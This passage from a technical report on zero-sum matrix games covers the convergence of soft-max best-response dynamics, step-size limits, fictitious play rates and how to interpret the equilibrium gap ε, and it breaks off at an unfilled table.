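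So x and y converge to the same pair (x\*, y\*) from every starting point. If x and y are past frequencies, current behaviour also converges, unlike under exact best replies, because players draw their actions from p(y) and q(x), which vary continuously with y and x and so approach p(y\*) = x\* and q(x\*) = y\*.

Uniqueness also has a direct proof that needs neither V nor the dynamics. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives one for a wider class of games, and for a matrix game it goes as follows. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both soft-max equilibria. Taking logarithms of the soft-max formula and subtracting gives, for every row i,

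τ(log x_i − log x′_i) = (A(y − y′))_i + a constant.

Multiply by x_i − x′_i and add over the rows. The constant disappears, and

τ[KL(x‖x′) + KL(x′‖x)] = (x − x′)ᵀA(y − y′).

The column player's equation has the same right-hand side with the opposite sign. Adding the two equations shows that a sum of KL divergences is zero, so every divergence is zero and the two equilibria coincide.

This holds even when the original game has many saddle points. In Moon's three-column game, with rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4), we can find the soft-max equilibrium by symmetry. Swapping the two rows and the first two columns leaves the game unchanged, so it must also leave the only soft-max equilibrium unchanged. The row player therefore plays (1/2, 1/2) at every temperature. Against that strategy, the column player's expected losses from the three columns are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and at τ = 0.1 the column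 player's reply is (0.07, 0.07, 0.86).

### The example at three temperatures

At τ = 0.1, setting both rates of change to zero in the first example gives

x₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6y₁ − 2)/0.1))
y₁ = 1 / (1 + exp((6x₁ − 2)/0.1))

The solution is x₁ = 0.346 and y₁ = 0.323, near the saddle point at 1/3 but not on it. (The true gap at this point is a separate calculation, since V is zero there by construction.)

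At the even start, the two log-sum-exp terms are 1.000 and 0.000 to three decimals, and the entropy terms subtract 2 × 0.1 × log 2 = 0.139, so V(0) = 0.861. The bound 0.861e^(−t) is 0.317 at t = 1, 0.043 at t = 3 and 0.0096 at t = 4.5, so V is below 0.01 by then.

By Pinsker's inequality, this guarantees only that x₁ and y₁ are within 0.22 of their final values. To guarantee that both are within 0.01, V must be below 0.00002, which the bound ensures by t = 10.7. The actual process is faster than the bound because KL(p‖x) and KL(x‖p) are almost equal near the rest point, so V̇ is close to −2V and V shrinks like e^(−2t).

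The players' strategies spiral into the rest point, following a damped version of the cycle that single actions follow in this game. Hofbauer and Hopkins analyse this by linearising the equations near the rest point. The part that links the two players has only imaginary eigenvalues, which produce rotation, and the −x and −y terms add −1 to each eigenvalue. The distance from the rest point therefore shrinks like e^(−t) at every temperature, but the speed of rotation depends on τ. In the example, this speed is 6√(x₁x₂y₁y₂)/τ radians per unit of time, with the probabilities taken at the rest point.

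| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest point (x₁, y₁) | (0.466, 0.311) | (0.346, 0.323) | (0.334, 0.332) |
| V at the even start | 0.240 | 0.861 | 0.986 |
| V certainly below 0.01 by | t = 3.2 | t = 4.5 | t = 4.6 |
| Time for one turn near the rest point | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Distance left after one turn | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Lowering the temperature a hundredfold barely changes the bound on convergence time. If both players start with uniform strategies, V(0) is at most the true gap, which is at most the range of A (its largest entry minus its smallest). V therefore falls below any target δ by time log(range/δ), regardless of the number of rows and columns.

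The number of turns does depend on τ. At τ = 1 the strategies are practically at rest after one turn, while at τ = 0.01 they circle about twenty times per unit of time. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows the same trade-off in simulated trajectories, where less smoothing brings the rest point closer to the Nash equilibrium but makes the path cycle more. In continuous time the extra turns don't hinder convergence. But a computer has to follow the path in discrete steps, and a step that is long compared with a turn can move the strategies away from the rest point.

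### Unequal temperatures and speeds

The two players need not have the same temperature. Give the row player τ₁ and the column player τ₂, and use each player's own temperature in that player's half of V:

V = τ₁KL(x‖p(y)) + τ₂KL(y‖q(x)).

The cross terms contain no temperature, so they cancel as before, and

V̇ = −V − τ₁KL(p‖x) − τ₂KL(q‖y).

When the players have different temperatures, there is again one rest point, and the convergence rate is again at least e^(−t). Hofbauer and Hopkins cover this case through their rescaled zero-sum games, in which one player's payoffs may be multiplied by a positive constant. Temperature is measured in payoff units, so a zero-sum game with unequal temperatures is equivalent to a rescaled game with equal ones.

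The rest point does move. In the example, with τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 1, it is x₁ = 0.451 and y₁ = 0.330. The row player has the lower temperature, yet its strategy ends up far from 1/3. This is because, at a rest point, x has to make the column player's soft-max reply equal to y. A column player with a high temperature needs a larger cost difference to keep column 1 at about one third, and only the row player's mixture can create that difference. Bringing x₁ near its saddle-point value in this game therefore requires lowering the column player's temperature.

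If the players move at different speeds, a for the row player and b for the column player, the cross term in V̇₁ is multiplied by b and the one in V̇₂ by a, so they no longer cancel in V₁ + V₂. They do cancel in aV₁ + bV₂, which falls at least as fast as e^(−ct), where c is the smaller of the two speeds. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) uses a weighted sum of this kind as a single Lyapunov function for exact and soft-max replies, unequal temperatures and unequal step sizes.

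## Taking discrete steps: step size, number of rounds and comparison with fictitious play

A computer follows the dynamics in rounds. The user picks a temperature τ and a step size β between 0 and 1, starts both players at even mixtures, and repeats three operations:

1. compute the payoffs Ay and the costs Aᵀx from the current pair;
2. turn them into the soft-max replies p(y) and q(x);
3. replace x by x + β(p(y) − x) and y by y + β(q(x) − y).

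In the example game at τ = 0.1, one round with β = 0.01 moves the even pair to x₁ = 0.505 and y₁ = 0.495. Running T rounds covers about βT units of continuous time. The temperature had no effect on the guaranteed speed in continuous time, but it has a large effect when speed is measured in rounds, because it limits how big β can be.

### Why a low temperature needs small steps

Suppose the pair is already close to the rest point, with x₁ off by a small amount a and y₁ off by b. The row player's reply then shifts by 6x₁x₂b/τ and the column player's by −6y₁y₂a/τ, with the probabilities taken at the rest point. One round changes the errors to

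a ← (1 − β)a + β(6x₁x₂/τ)b
b ← (1 − β)b − β(6y₁y₂/τ)a

The continuous dynamics have eigenvalues −1 ± iω/τ here, where ω = 6√(x₁x₂y₁y₂). The eigenvalues of the discrete round are 1 − β ± iβω/τ. Errors die out if these have length below 1, that is, if (1 − β)² + β²ω²/τ² < 1, which rearranges to

β < 2 / (1 + ω²/τ²).

The true path spirals inward, but each round moves along a straight line tangent to it and so lands slightly outside the curve. This outward error grows with the square of the step and the square of the rotation speed ω/τ. If the steps are too long, it exceeds the inward pull. The distance to equilibrium shrinks fastest per round when the step is half the largest stable step.

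| τ | Step limit | Fastest step | Rounds to cut a small error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0056 | 820 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.000056 | 82,000 |

Once τ is small, each tenfold cut in temperature requires about a hundred times as many rounds. This problem disappears at high temperatures. Faizal and colleagues note that the soft-max reply is then a contraction, meaning that it changes by less than the opponent's strategy does. In the example, this happens above τ = 1.5, where the players can use β = 1.

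Larger games have several rotation speeds ω, and the fastest determines the largest stable step. The sum of the squares of the ω's is at most the variance of the payment when both players draw their actions from their rest-point strategies. No ω can therefore exceed R/2, where R is the range of A, however many actions there are. Any step below 2/(1 + R²/(4τ²)) is thus locally stable in every matrix game. For the example at τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.005, about half the true limit.

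Small steps are needed when the saddle point is mixed, but much longer steps are possible when the only saddle point is a pair of single actions, each strictly better than its alternatives. At low temperature, the other actions then have almost no probability, so small errors barely change the replies, ω/τ goes to zero, and any β up to 1 is locally stable.

### What an oversized step looks like

With step size β = 1 and temperature τ = 0.1, play in the example game jumps from both players mixing evenly to row 1 against column 2, then cycles through all four pairs of single actions. The gap repeats the sequence 2, 2, 4, 4, always above its starting value of 1.

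A moderately oversized step is harder to recognise, because the gap falls at first. With β = 0.05, more than four times the limit, the pair moves inwards for about sixty rounds and then settles into a loop that takes 21 or 22 rounds. There, x₁ swings between 0.28 and 0.47 and y₁ between 0.23 and 0.41, while the gap stays between 0.22 and 0.37.

Smoothing bias also makes the gap stop falling, but then the strategies stop changing and the regularised gap V is close to zero. If the strategies keep circling, the step is too large. If the cause is still unclear, rerunning with a smaller β will show which it is.

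The size of the remaining gap depends on the step size β. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, prove that a step of β towards exact best replies multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − β, provided both best replies are still best replies after the step. This is the discrete counterpart of ẇ = −w. If a best reply changes during a step, the player spends the rest of the step moving towards an action that is no longer best, and the gap ends up larger than 1 − β times its previous value.

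We can roughly estimate the size of the loop in the example by balancing what each turn adds to the gap against what it removes. Each turn has four such changes, which together add about 6β. A turn at gap w takes about 3.4w units of time, during which the inward pull removes about 3.4w². These amounts are equal at w ≈ (4/3)√β, which is 0.30 for β = 0.05 and lies in the middle of the observed range. Because w scales with √β, halving this kind of error takes a step four times smaller.

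### How many rounds guarantee a given gap

The step limit concerns small errors near the rest point. For a guarantee from the even start, in every matrix game, Faizal and colleagues assume that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, that both players know A, and that each sees the other's exact mixed strategy in every round. Let N be the larger of n and m. After T rounds with a constant step, the gap is at most

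(1 − β)^T · U₀ + 2N²β/τ + 2τ log N.

The first term is the remaining effect of the starting point, the second is the error from taking finite steps, and the third bounds the smoothing bias.

U₀ is the starting value of U, the sum of the two players' log-sum-exps. U is V without the terms −τH(x) and −τH(y). Dropping these terms makes the discrete proof possible because the curvature of U is at most N²/τ. The curvature of entropy has no bound as a probability approaches zero, and soft-max replies at low temperature produce extremely small probabilities. An earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues used V itself and obtained round counts that grow exponentially in 1/ε. U never reaches zero, but it is always at least as large as the true gap, so an upper bound on U also bounds the gap.

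The proof expands U to second order over one round. The players' cross terms cancel as in continuous time, which leaves a first-order change of at most −βU + 2βτ log N. The squared distance moved is at most 4β², so the second-order term adds at most 2N²β²/τ. Applying the resulting inequality T times gives the bound.

To reach a gap of ε, it is enough to make each term at most ε/3. The bias term requires τ = ε/(6 log N). The step term then requires β = ε²/(36N² log N), and the number of rounds is log(3U₀/ε)/β. Faizal and colleagues choose slightly different constants and give the number of rounds as N³/ε² times a logarithm. They remove the logarithm by using a step size of c/k in round k, with c between 1 and 2.

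The N² in the step term can be avoided by bounding the curvature of U only in the direction the players move. Along that direction, no action's payoff can change faster than 2β per round, because payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the variance of these rates of change across actions is at most 4β². This replaces 2N²β/τ with 4β/τ. The number of rounds then grows only with log N, apart from the term for the starting point, and falls by a factor of 5,000 for a game with 100 actions.

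The dependence on ε is harder to reduce. In any game where the bias is proportional to τ, τ must shrink in proportion to ε, and in games that need mixing, the local step limit is proportional to τ². At a fixed temperature, no constant step can avoid the resulting 1/ε² factor in the number of rounds.

The constants in the guarantee are conservative, however. Dividing the example's payoffs by 3 puts them between −1 and 1. For a gap of 0.01 on that scale, the balanced choice above gives a step of one millionth and 4.6 million rounds, but the local limit at the same temperature is about 58 times that step. It is sensible to start with a step near the local limit and reduce it only if orbiting appears.

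In August 2025, Faizal and colleagues revised the paper to cover zero-sum polymatrix games, in which several players play separate two-player games against one another and all players' payoffs add up to zero.

### Sampled actions and stochastic approximation

Smooth fictitious play makes two changes to the algorithm. The step after T rounds is 1/(T + 1), and each player draws one action from the soft-max reply instead of moving towards the whole reply. The row player's frequencies change by

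(action drawn − x) / (T + 1),

where the action drawn is a vector with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. Its average is p(y), so the expected change is (p(y) − x)/(T + 1). That is a step of the smooth best-response dynamics plus noise with mean zero.

Stochastic approximation theory covers such processes. The steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, so the process can travel any distance, and their squares have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise converges. The step size also eventually falls below any stability limit, which takes about ninety rounds in the example at τ = 0.1.

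Convergence of the differential equation doesn't guarantee convergence of the noisy process. Hofbauer and Sandholm illustrate this with a flow on a circle that moves clockwise everywhere except at one rest point. Every solution ends at the rest point, but noise can push the process just past that point and send it round again, so in the long run it visits the whole circle infinitely often. They therefore work with chain recurrent points, to which the flow can return if it receives arbitrarily small jumps at separated moments. Every point on the circle is chain recurrent.

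In a zero-sum game the Lyapunov function V rules this out, and the soft-max equilibrium is the only chain recurrent point. Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that the frequencies converge to it with probability one from any starting point.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, but linearising near the rest point gives an estimate of the noise. Each player's error affects the other's, and these effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the variance. Once 1/T is well below the step limit, each player's frequencies vary about as much as if the player had made T independent draws from the soft-max equilibrium. For the example at τ = 0.1, the standard deviation of x₁ is √(x₁x₂/T), or 0.005 after 10,000 rounds. With a small constant step, the standard deviation levels off at √(βx₁x₂/2) instead of shrinking to zero.

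### How fast fictitious play converges

Ordinary fictitious play also takes steps of 1/(T + 1), but towards exact best replies. Each player plays a single action per round, so updating the running totals means adding one row and one column of A, which takes n + m additions. A full soft-max round needs about 2nm multiplications. With a thousand actions on each side, that is 2,000 additions against about 2 million multiplications. Smooth fictitious play with sampled actions needs the same additions as the ordinary version, plus an exponential for each action.

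Fictitious play converges steadily in the example. Setting β = 1/T in the balance used for the oversized step gives a predicted gap of about 1.9/√T. The gap in the run described at the beginning of the report stays close to this prediction.

| Rounds | Gap under fictitious play | 1.9/√T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

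Fictitious play reaches a gap of 0.03 after about 4,000 rounds, while the soft-max guarantee requires 4.6 million rounds for the same gap. So for a small game like this one, the guarantee is no reason to prefer the smoothed method.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap falls at least as fast as T^(−1/2) in every matrix game. A year earlier, Shapiro had derived a much weaker bound, T^(−1/(n+m−2)), from Robinson's proof. When each player has ten actions, reducing that bound tenfold takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In continuous time, the gap falls at a rate of 1/T in all games. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, notes the large difference between the discrete and continuous versions. The difference arises because discrete play overshoots each time the best reply changes.

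The first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture depended on ties. In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan took the n-by-n identity matrix and let an adversary break ties between best replies differently from round to round. The gap then falls only as T^(−1/n). This left open whether the conjecture holds when ties are broken by a fixed rule. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that it does for the identity matrix and other positive diagonal matrices.

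Wang settled the question with a ten-by-ten game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap falls only as T^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth, played once, sets the starting totals. Play stays in one copy for a long time, then moves to the next.

The slow rate comes from adding up rounds and payoffs across phases. Phase j lasts about j² rounds and raises the best action's total payoff by about j, the square root of the phase's length, as a fresh game of rock-paper-scissors would. After j phases, the number of rounds T is about j³ and the best total is about j². The gap is proportional to the best total divided by T, so it shrinks like 1/j, or T^(−1/3). In a single game of rock-paper-scissors, the best total would grow more slowly as rounds accumulate, but here the links between the copies make every phase start afresh.

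Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, apply the idea recursively. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at exactly the order T^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. They developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has been checked in Lean.

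| Actions per player | Rate of the gap | Extra rounds for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 11 | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 20 | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 76 | T^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

They also give a seven-by-seven game, smaller than Wang's, with rate T^(−1/3). No single positive exponent bounds the convergence rate of fictitious play in all matrix games. It remains open whether the exponent can be as low as order 1/n in an n-by-n game with a fixed rule for ties, and which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

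The soft-max guarantee looks much better by comparison. The number of rounds needed to reach a target ε grows as 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, in every matrix game, including those constructed to make fictitious play converge slowly. The user has to fix ε in advance because it determines the temperature, and further rounds at that temperature will not remove the bias.

### Recent variants

Markakis and Santorinaios keep exact best replies but change how the step size is chosen. In every round their method, almost greedy fictitious play, searches for the step that makes the next gap smallest. If a step of zero is allowed, the players can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with rock first move two thirds of the way to paper, where paper and scissors are equally good replies. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, any further step widens the gap, so the best step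 is zero in every later round. Requiring a minimum step δ moves the players past such ties.

In their random 50-by-50 games, the gap fell roughly as 50/T until the minimum step stopped further progress. Reaching a gap of 10⁻⁴ took just over 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for fictitious play, even though each soft-max round takes more computation. In a 500-by-500 game, the gap was again proportional to the number of actions divided by T.

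Their theorem gives a rate of 1/(κT) down to a floor of order √(δ/κ), where κ is based on the ratio of the best reply's lead over the next-best action to the gap. This rate is less well supported than the experimental results. The proof uses κ as a lower bound on the ratio, but κ is defined as the ratio's largest value over all pairs of strategies, and the ratio is close to zero wherever two actions nearly tie. Random games are also an easier test than the games that Wang and Abernethy and colleagues constructed.

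Dziwoki and Horcik (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, instead change only the reply, adding random perturbations to the payoffs before choosing the best action, much like the shocks of Fudenberg and Kreps. This reduces the number of rounds both for fictitious play and for double oracle, a method that solves a small version of the game and adds best replies to it until no new ones appear. In some cases the expected number of rounds becomes logarithmic. The perturbation normally requires going through every action, which takes a lot of computation in very large games, but they show how to do it efficiently when the actions have an internal structure.

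## Measuring the gap and reading ε

The true gap, max_i (Ay)_i − min_j (Aᵀx)_j, measures how good the final pair (x, y) is. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the algorithm already computes Ay and Aᵀx in every round. Checking pure strategies is enough, since a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of their payoffs and so never beats the best one.

The largest entry of Ay depends only on y, and the smallest entry of Aᵀx depends only on x. A user can therefore keep the best x and the best y found so far, even from different rounds, and report the gap of that pair. Averaging is also safe because the gap is jointly convex (Abe, Ariu and Wang, *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, 2026), so the gap of an averaged pair is at most the average of the gaps. This helps when too large a step leaves the strategies circling the rest point.

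The calculation is less reliable when the user has to estimate payoffs by sampling. The largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high and the smallest too low, so the estimated gap is too large, especially where actions tie. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) finds that under sampled play this bias can hide an equilibrium that uses every action. In the example game, suppose the players are at the saddle point and the user estimates the average payment for each row and column from 100 separate draws. The estimated gap then averages about 0.17, although the true gap is zero.

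### Why the true gap and the regularised gap both matter

The regularised gap V measures how close the process is to its rest point, while the true gap measures how good the pair is in the original game. In the example at τ = 1, ranking the three pairs by V gives a different order from ranking them by the true gap.

| Pair | True gap | Regularised gap V |
|---|---|---|
| Both players mix evenly | 1 | 0.240 |
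| Saddle point | 0 | 0.113 |
| Soft-max equilibrium | 0.311 | 0 |

If the process started at the saddle point, it would move away, with V falling from 0.113 to 0 and the true gap rising from 0 to 0.311. Anyone who tracked only V would think the run had solved the game. Tracking only the true gap could lead them to keep adding rounds, although only a lower temperature would help.

An inequality connects the two. V is the sum of the two players' log-sum-exps minus τH(x) and τH(y), and a log-sum-exp is never below the player's largest payoff. Therefore

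true gap ≤ V + τ(H(x) + H(y)) ≤ V + τ(log n + log m).

*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second form, with the larger of n and m in both logarithms, and calls the added term the smoothing bias. The first form is tighter whenever a player favours some actions, and requires only the entropies of the current strategies.

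The difference between the two gaps also has an exact formula. The largest payoff equals the log-sum-exp minus τ times the min-entropy of the soft-max reply. Substituting this for both players gives

true gap = V + τ[H(x) − H_∞(p(y)) + H(y) − H_∞(q(x))],

which holds at every pair. For the even pair at τ = 1, both entropies are 0.693 and both min-entropies are 0.313, so the formula gives 0.240 + 2 × 0.380 = 1.

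### The exact gap at the soft-max equilibrium

At the soft-max equilibrium, V is zero and each strategy is its own player's soft-max reply, so the formula becomes

gap = τ[H(x) − H_∞(x) + H(y) − H_∞(y)].

Each half of the gap is the amount one player gives up by using a soft-max reply instead of a best response to a fixed opponent. At τ = 1, the example's rest point is x₁ = 0.466 and y₁ = 0.311. The row player's expected payoffs are 0.243 and 0.379 for the two rows, and the column player's expected losses are 0.865 and 0.068 for the two columns, so the gap is 0.379 − 0.068 = 0.311. The entropy formula gives the same total, with 0.063 from the row player and 0.248 from the column player.

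| τ | Row player's possible gain | Column player's possible gain | Gap | τ(log n + log m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.248 | 0.311 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.0139 |

The usual bound is three to four times too high here because it leaves out the min-entropies. Adding the two players' sharp one-player bounds gives a better limit that still requires no knowledge of A:

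gap ≤ τ[W((n−1)/e) + W((m−1)/e)].

For a two-by-two game this bound is 0.557τ, and no smaller multiple of τ works for all such games. The bound can be reached when every payment is a number for the row plus a number for the column, because neither player's choice then affects the other's comparison of actions, and both can have their worst-case loss at once.

Faizal and colleagues recommend a temperature of τ = ε/(2 log N), where N is the larger number of actions, to keep the equilibrium gap within ε. For ε = 0.01 in a two-by-two game, this gives 0.0072, whereas the sharper limit allows 0.018. The higher temperature permits larger steps, but in the worst case it produces a gap of 0.01 even after the run converges, so stopping earlier could push the gap above ε.

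The smoothing bias is zero exactly when mixing evenly over all actions is a saddle point, as in rock-paper-scissors. In every other game it is positive at every temperature. This is because H and H_∞ are equal only when a strategy gives equal probability to every action it uses, and a soft-max reply uses every action.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the bias with a three-by-three game in which the saddle point leaves one row and one column unused when one payoff is large. They ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds at each temperature, and the average true gap settled higher at higher τ. They attribute this to soft-max play putting probability on actions that the saddle point never uses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-by-two example has a positive bias even though its saddle point uses both actions of each player. The simulated players also estimated payoffs from experience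 and used constant step sizes, so some of the remaining gap may have come from noise.

### What a gap of ε guarantees

A gap of at most ε makes the pair an ε-saddle point, so neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Since the game's value v lies between the two terms of the gap, the row player earns at least v − ε on average by playing x, whatever the column player does. Similarly, the column player loses at most v + ε on average by playing y, whatever the row player does.

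The gap can be divided between the players either by what each could gain against the current opponent or by how far each falls short of guaranteeing the value of the game. The two divisions are very different for the soft-max equilibrium at τ = 1.

| | Row player | Column player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible gain against the current opponent | 0.063 | 0.248 | 0.311 |
| Shortfall from the value against the worst opponent | 0.266 | 0.045 | 0.311 |

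The row player has little to gain by switching, but its strategy guarantees only 0.068, far below the value of 1/3. The column player could exploit this by always choosing column 2. The shortfall depends only on the player's own strategy, so it is the measure to use when judging whether that strategy is safe against a new opponent.

### Conventions for ε

Published results use ε for at least three related quantities. The table shows what each one implies about the other two.

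| Meaning of ε | What follows |
|---|---|
| The summed gap is at most ε | Each player's possible gain is at most ε, and each strategy secures the value to within ε |
| Each player's possible gain is at most ε | The summed gap is at most 2ε, and each strategy secures the value to within 2ε |
| Each strategy secures the value to within ε | The summed gap is at most 2ε, and each player's possible gain is at most 2ε |

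The third meaning defines an ε-optimal strategy. Sorin (2021), in *Dynamics in Games*, proves that two ε-optimal strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, and the example game shows that the factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose the row player uses row 1 with probability 2/3 and the column player always chooses column 2. The row player's strategy guarantees at least −1/3 and the column player's limits the payment to 1, so both guarantees are 2/3 away from the value. The average payment is −1/3, and the row player could raise it to 1 by switching to row 2, a gain of 4/3, which is twice 2/3.

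The term "exploitability" is similarly ambiguous, since some writers use it for the summed gap and others for half of it. The choice affects the amount of computation. Someone who needs each player's gain, rather than the sum, to be at most ε can double the temperature τ given by the usual bound. In games that need mixing, the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/τ² at low temperatures, so doubling τ cuts the number of rounds by about three quarters.

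The choice of payoff scale can change the reported gap by another factor of two. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number multiplies the gap by the same number, while adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Markakis and Santorinaios put payoffs between 0 and 1, and Faizal and colleagues put them between −1 and 1. The example's gap of 0.046 at τ = 0.1 becomes 0.0115 if payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and 0.023 if they run from −1 to 1, so the same pair meets a target of 0.02 only on the 0-to-1 scale. Stating the gap as a share of the payoff range, here 1.15%, removes this dependence on scale.

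A stricter definition, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, requires every action with positive probability to be within ε of the best action. Soft-max strategies do badly by this standard because they give every action positive probability. In Moon's three-column game at τ = 0.1, the soft-max equilibrium has a gap of only 0.035, but the column player still chooses each of the first two columns with probability 0.07. Each of these columns has an expected loss 0.25 higher than the third, so the strategy pair is well supported only for ε of at least 0.25. In this game, if the column player drops those two columns, the result is an exact saddle point.

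### A small gap and the distance to a saddle point

If both strategies are close to a saddle point, the gap is small. If the two players together move a total probability d between actions, the gap changes by at most d times the range of A. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) derives the same kind of linear bound for a wider class of games, using only the fact that the payoff is linear in each player's strategy.

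A small gap does not guarantee that the strategies are close to a saddle point. Suppose the row player has only one row and the column player has three columns, with payoffs to the row player of 0, 0.001 and 1. The column player's only optimal strategy is to always choose the first column. Always choosing the second gives a gap of only 0.001, even though the column player never uses the optimal action.

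For a fixed matrix A, the Euclidean distance to the nearest saddle point is at most a constant times the gap. Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, study the smallest such constant, κ(A). Because the gap is convex, it decreases in some direction at every pair (x, y) that is not a saddle point. The gap is also the largest of finitely many linear functions of x and y, so its slopes in the direction of steepest descent take only finitely many values. κ(A) is one over the smallest of these slopes, so it is always finite.

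In the example game, κ is 0.71, and x₁ and y₁ can each differ from their saddle-point value of 1/3 by at most half the gap. At τ = 0.1 the gap is 0.046, so both are within 0.023 of 1/3. The actual differences are 0.012 and 0.011.

In the game with payments of 0, 0.001 and 1, κ is about 1,414. If the middle payment were exactly zero, the second column would also be optimal and κ would fall to about 1.2. A tiny rounding error in A can therefore change κ a thousandfold. Mordukhovich and colleagues give an exact formula for κ but warn that computing such a constant can be as hard as solving the original problem. A user usually knows the gap but not the distance.

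The choice between gap and distance also affects what researchers can prove about learning algorithms. Lazarsfeld and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, in which players adjust each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff and give extra weight to the latest round. For two-by-two games with a unique, fully mixed saddle point and payoffs between −1 and 1, they prove that the smallest gap in the first T rounds falls at a rate of about T^(−1/2), with the same constant for every game. They also prove that no such uniform guarantee exists for distance, because in some games every pair of strategies over a long run stays far from the saddle point, even though some of those pairs have a small gap.

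The regularised gap bounds the distance to the process's rest point, and the bound involves no constant that depends on A. However, that rest point may be some distance from any saddle point of the original game.

### Is ε an error?

So far, ε has measured a shortfall, which assumes that the matrix A contains everything the players care about. This assumption is right if someone adds entropy to make a calculation work. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) does this, using the soft-max equilibrium to find a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The user chooses τ, and the gap measures the error caused by that choice.

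The same paper notes that the soft-max equilibrium also describes players whose payoffs include random shocks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equilibrium two uses, modelling human behaviour that departs from Nash equilibrium and building algorithms that converge to a unique equilibrium. When the shocks are real, or when players really have control costs of the kind Hofbauer and Hopkins describe, τ is a property of the players. The soft-max equilibrium is then an exact Nash equilibrium of the game that includes those shocks or costs, so the players have no mistake to correct. The gap measures only how far they are from equilibrium in the game with payoffs A alone.

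At τ = 1, advice based on A alone would harm these players. By always choosing row 2, the row player would earn 0.063 more from A but lose the average benefit of τH(x) = 0.691 from responding to the shocks, for a net loss of 0.628. The figures are the same if the entropy term represents a control cost.

Even with real shocks, the row player's strategy still secures an average of only 0.068 from the payments in A. If a new opponent cares only about A and always chooses column 2, the average payment falls to that level. The gap therefore still matters to anyone who has to plan for a change of opponent.

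The two interpretations can also apply to different players in the same game. Suppose a program with τ = 0.1 plays the rows against a person whose shocks correspond to τ = 1. At the rest point the gap is 0.242. The program could gain only 0.009 of this by switching to its best reply, so lowering its temperature could recover no more than that while the person's strategy stays the same. The other 0.234 is what the person appears to give up when an observer ignores the shocks.

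Researchers who study real players often have to estimate τ from behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) considers the case where the payoffs are also unknown and infers both together. Doubling the payoffs and τ together leaves behaviour unchanged, so the observed choices alone cannot determine the scale. An observer who doesn't know A can still calculate the equilibrium gap as a multiple of τ. That multiple is H(x) − H_∞(x) + H(y) − H_∞(y), which depends only on how often the players choose each action. For example, if the soft-max equilibrium of a two-by-two zero-sum game has frequencies of 0.466 for row 1 and 0.311 for column 1, the gap is 0.311τ whatever the payoffs are.

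## How temperature moves the average payoff away from the value

Someone who has run the process to its rest point may want to know what the game is worth, and the average payoff there is the obvious estimate. It is easy to confuse it with two other numbers. The value v belongs to the original game and does not depend on τ. The average payoff is xᵀAy, with x and y taken at the soft-max equilibrium. The regularised value,

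v_τ = xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y),

is the value of the altered game, in which the players also care about entropy.

Both numbers stay within a multiple of τ of the value. At the soft-max equilibrium, the row player earns at least max_i (Ay)_i − τ log n, by the usual bound on the loss from a soft-max reply. The best row always earns at least v, whatever y is. The same argument for the column player gives an upper limit, so

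v − τ log n ≤ xᵀAy ≤ v + τ log m.

The sharp one-player losses can replace the logarithms here. In a two-by-two game, the average payoff is therefore within 0.28τ of the value.

For the regularised value, log n and log m change places:

v − τ log m ≤ v_τ ≤ v + τ log n.

The row player's entropy bonus adds between 0 and τ log n to the payoff of any strategy, so it raises the value by at most τ log n. The column player's bonus lowers it by at most τ log m. A game with one column and n rows, all with payoff c, reaches the upper limit. Its value and its average payoff at every temperature are both c, but v_τ, the value with the entropy bonuses, is c + τ log n.

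In the example game, v is 0.3333.

| τ | Average payoff | Regularised value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
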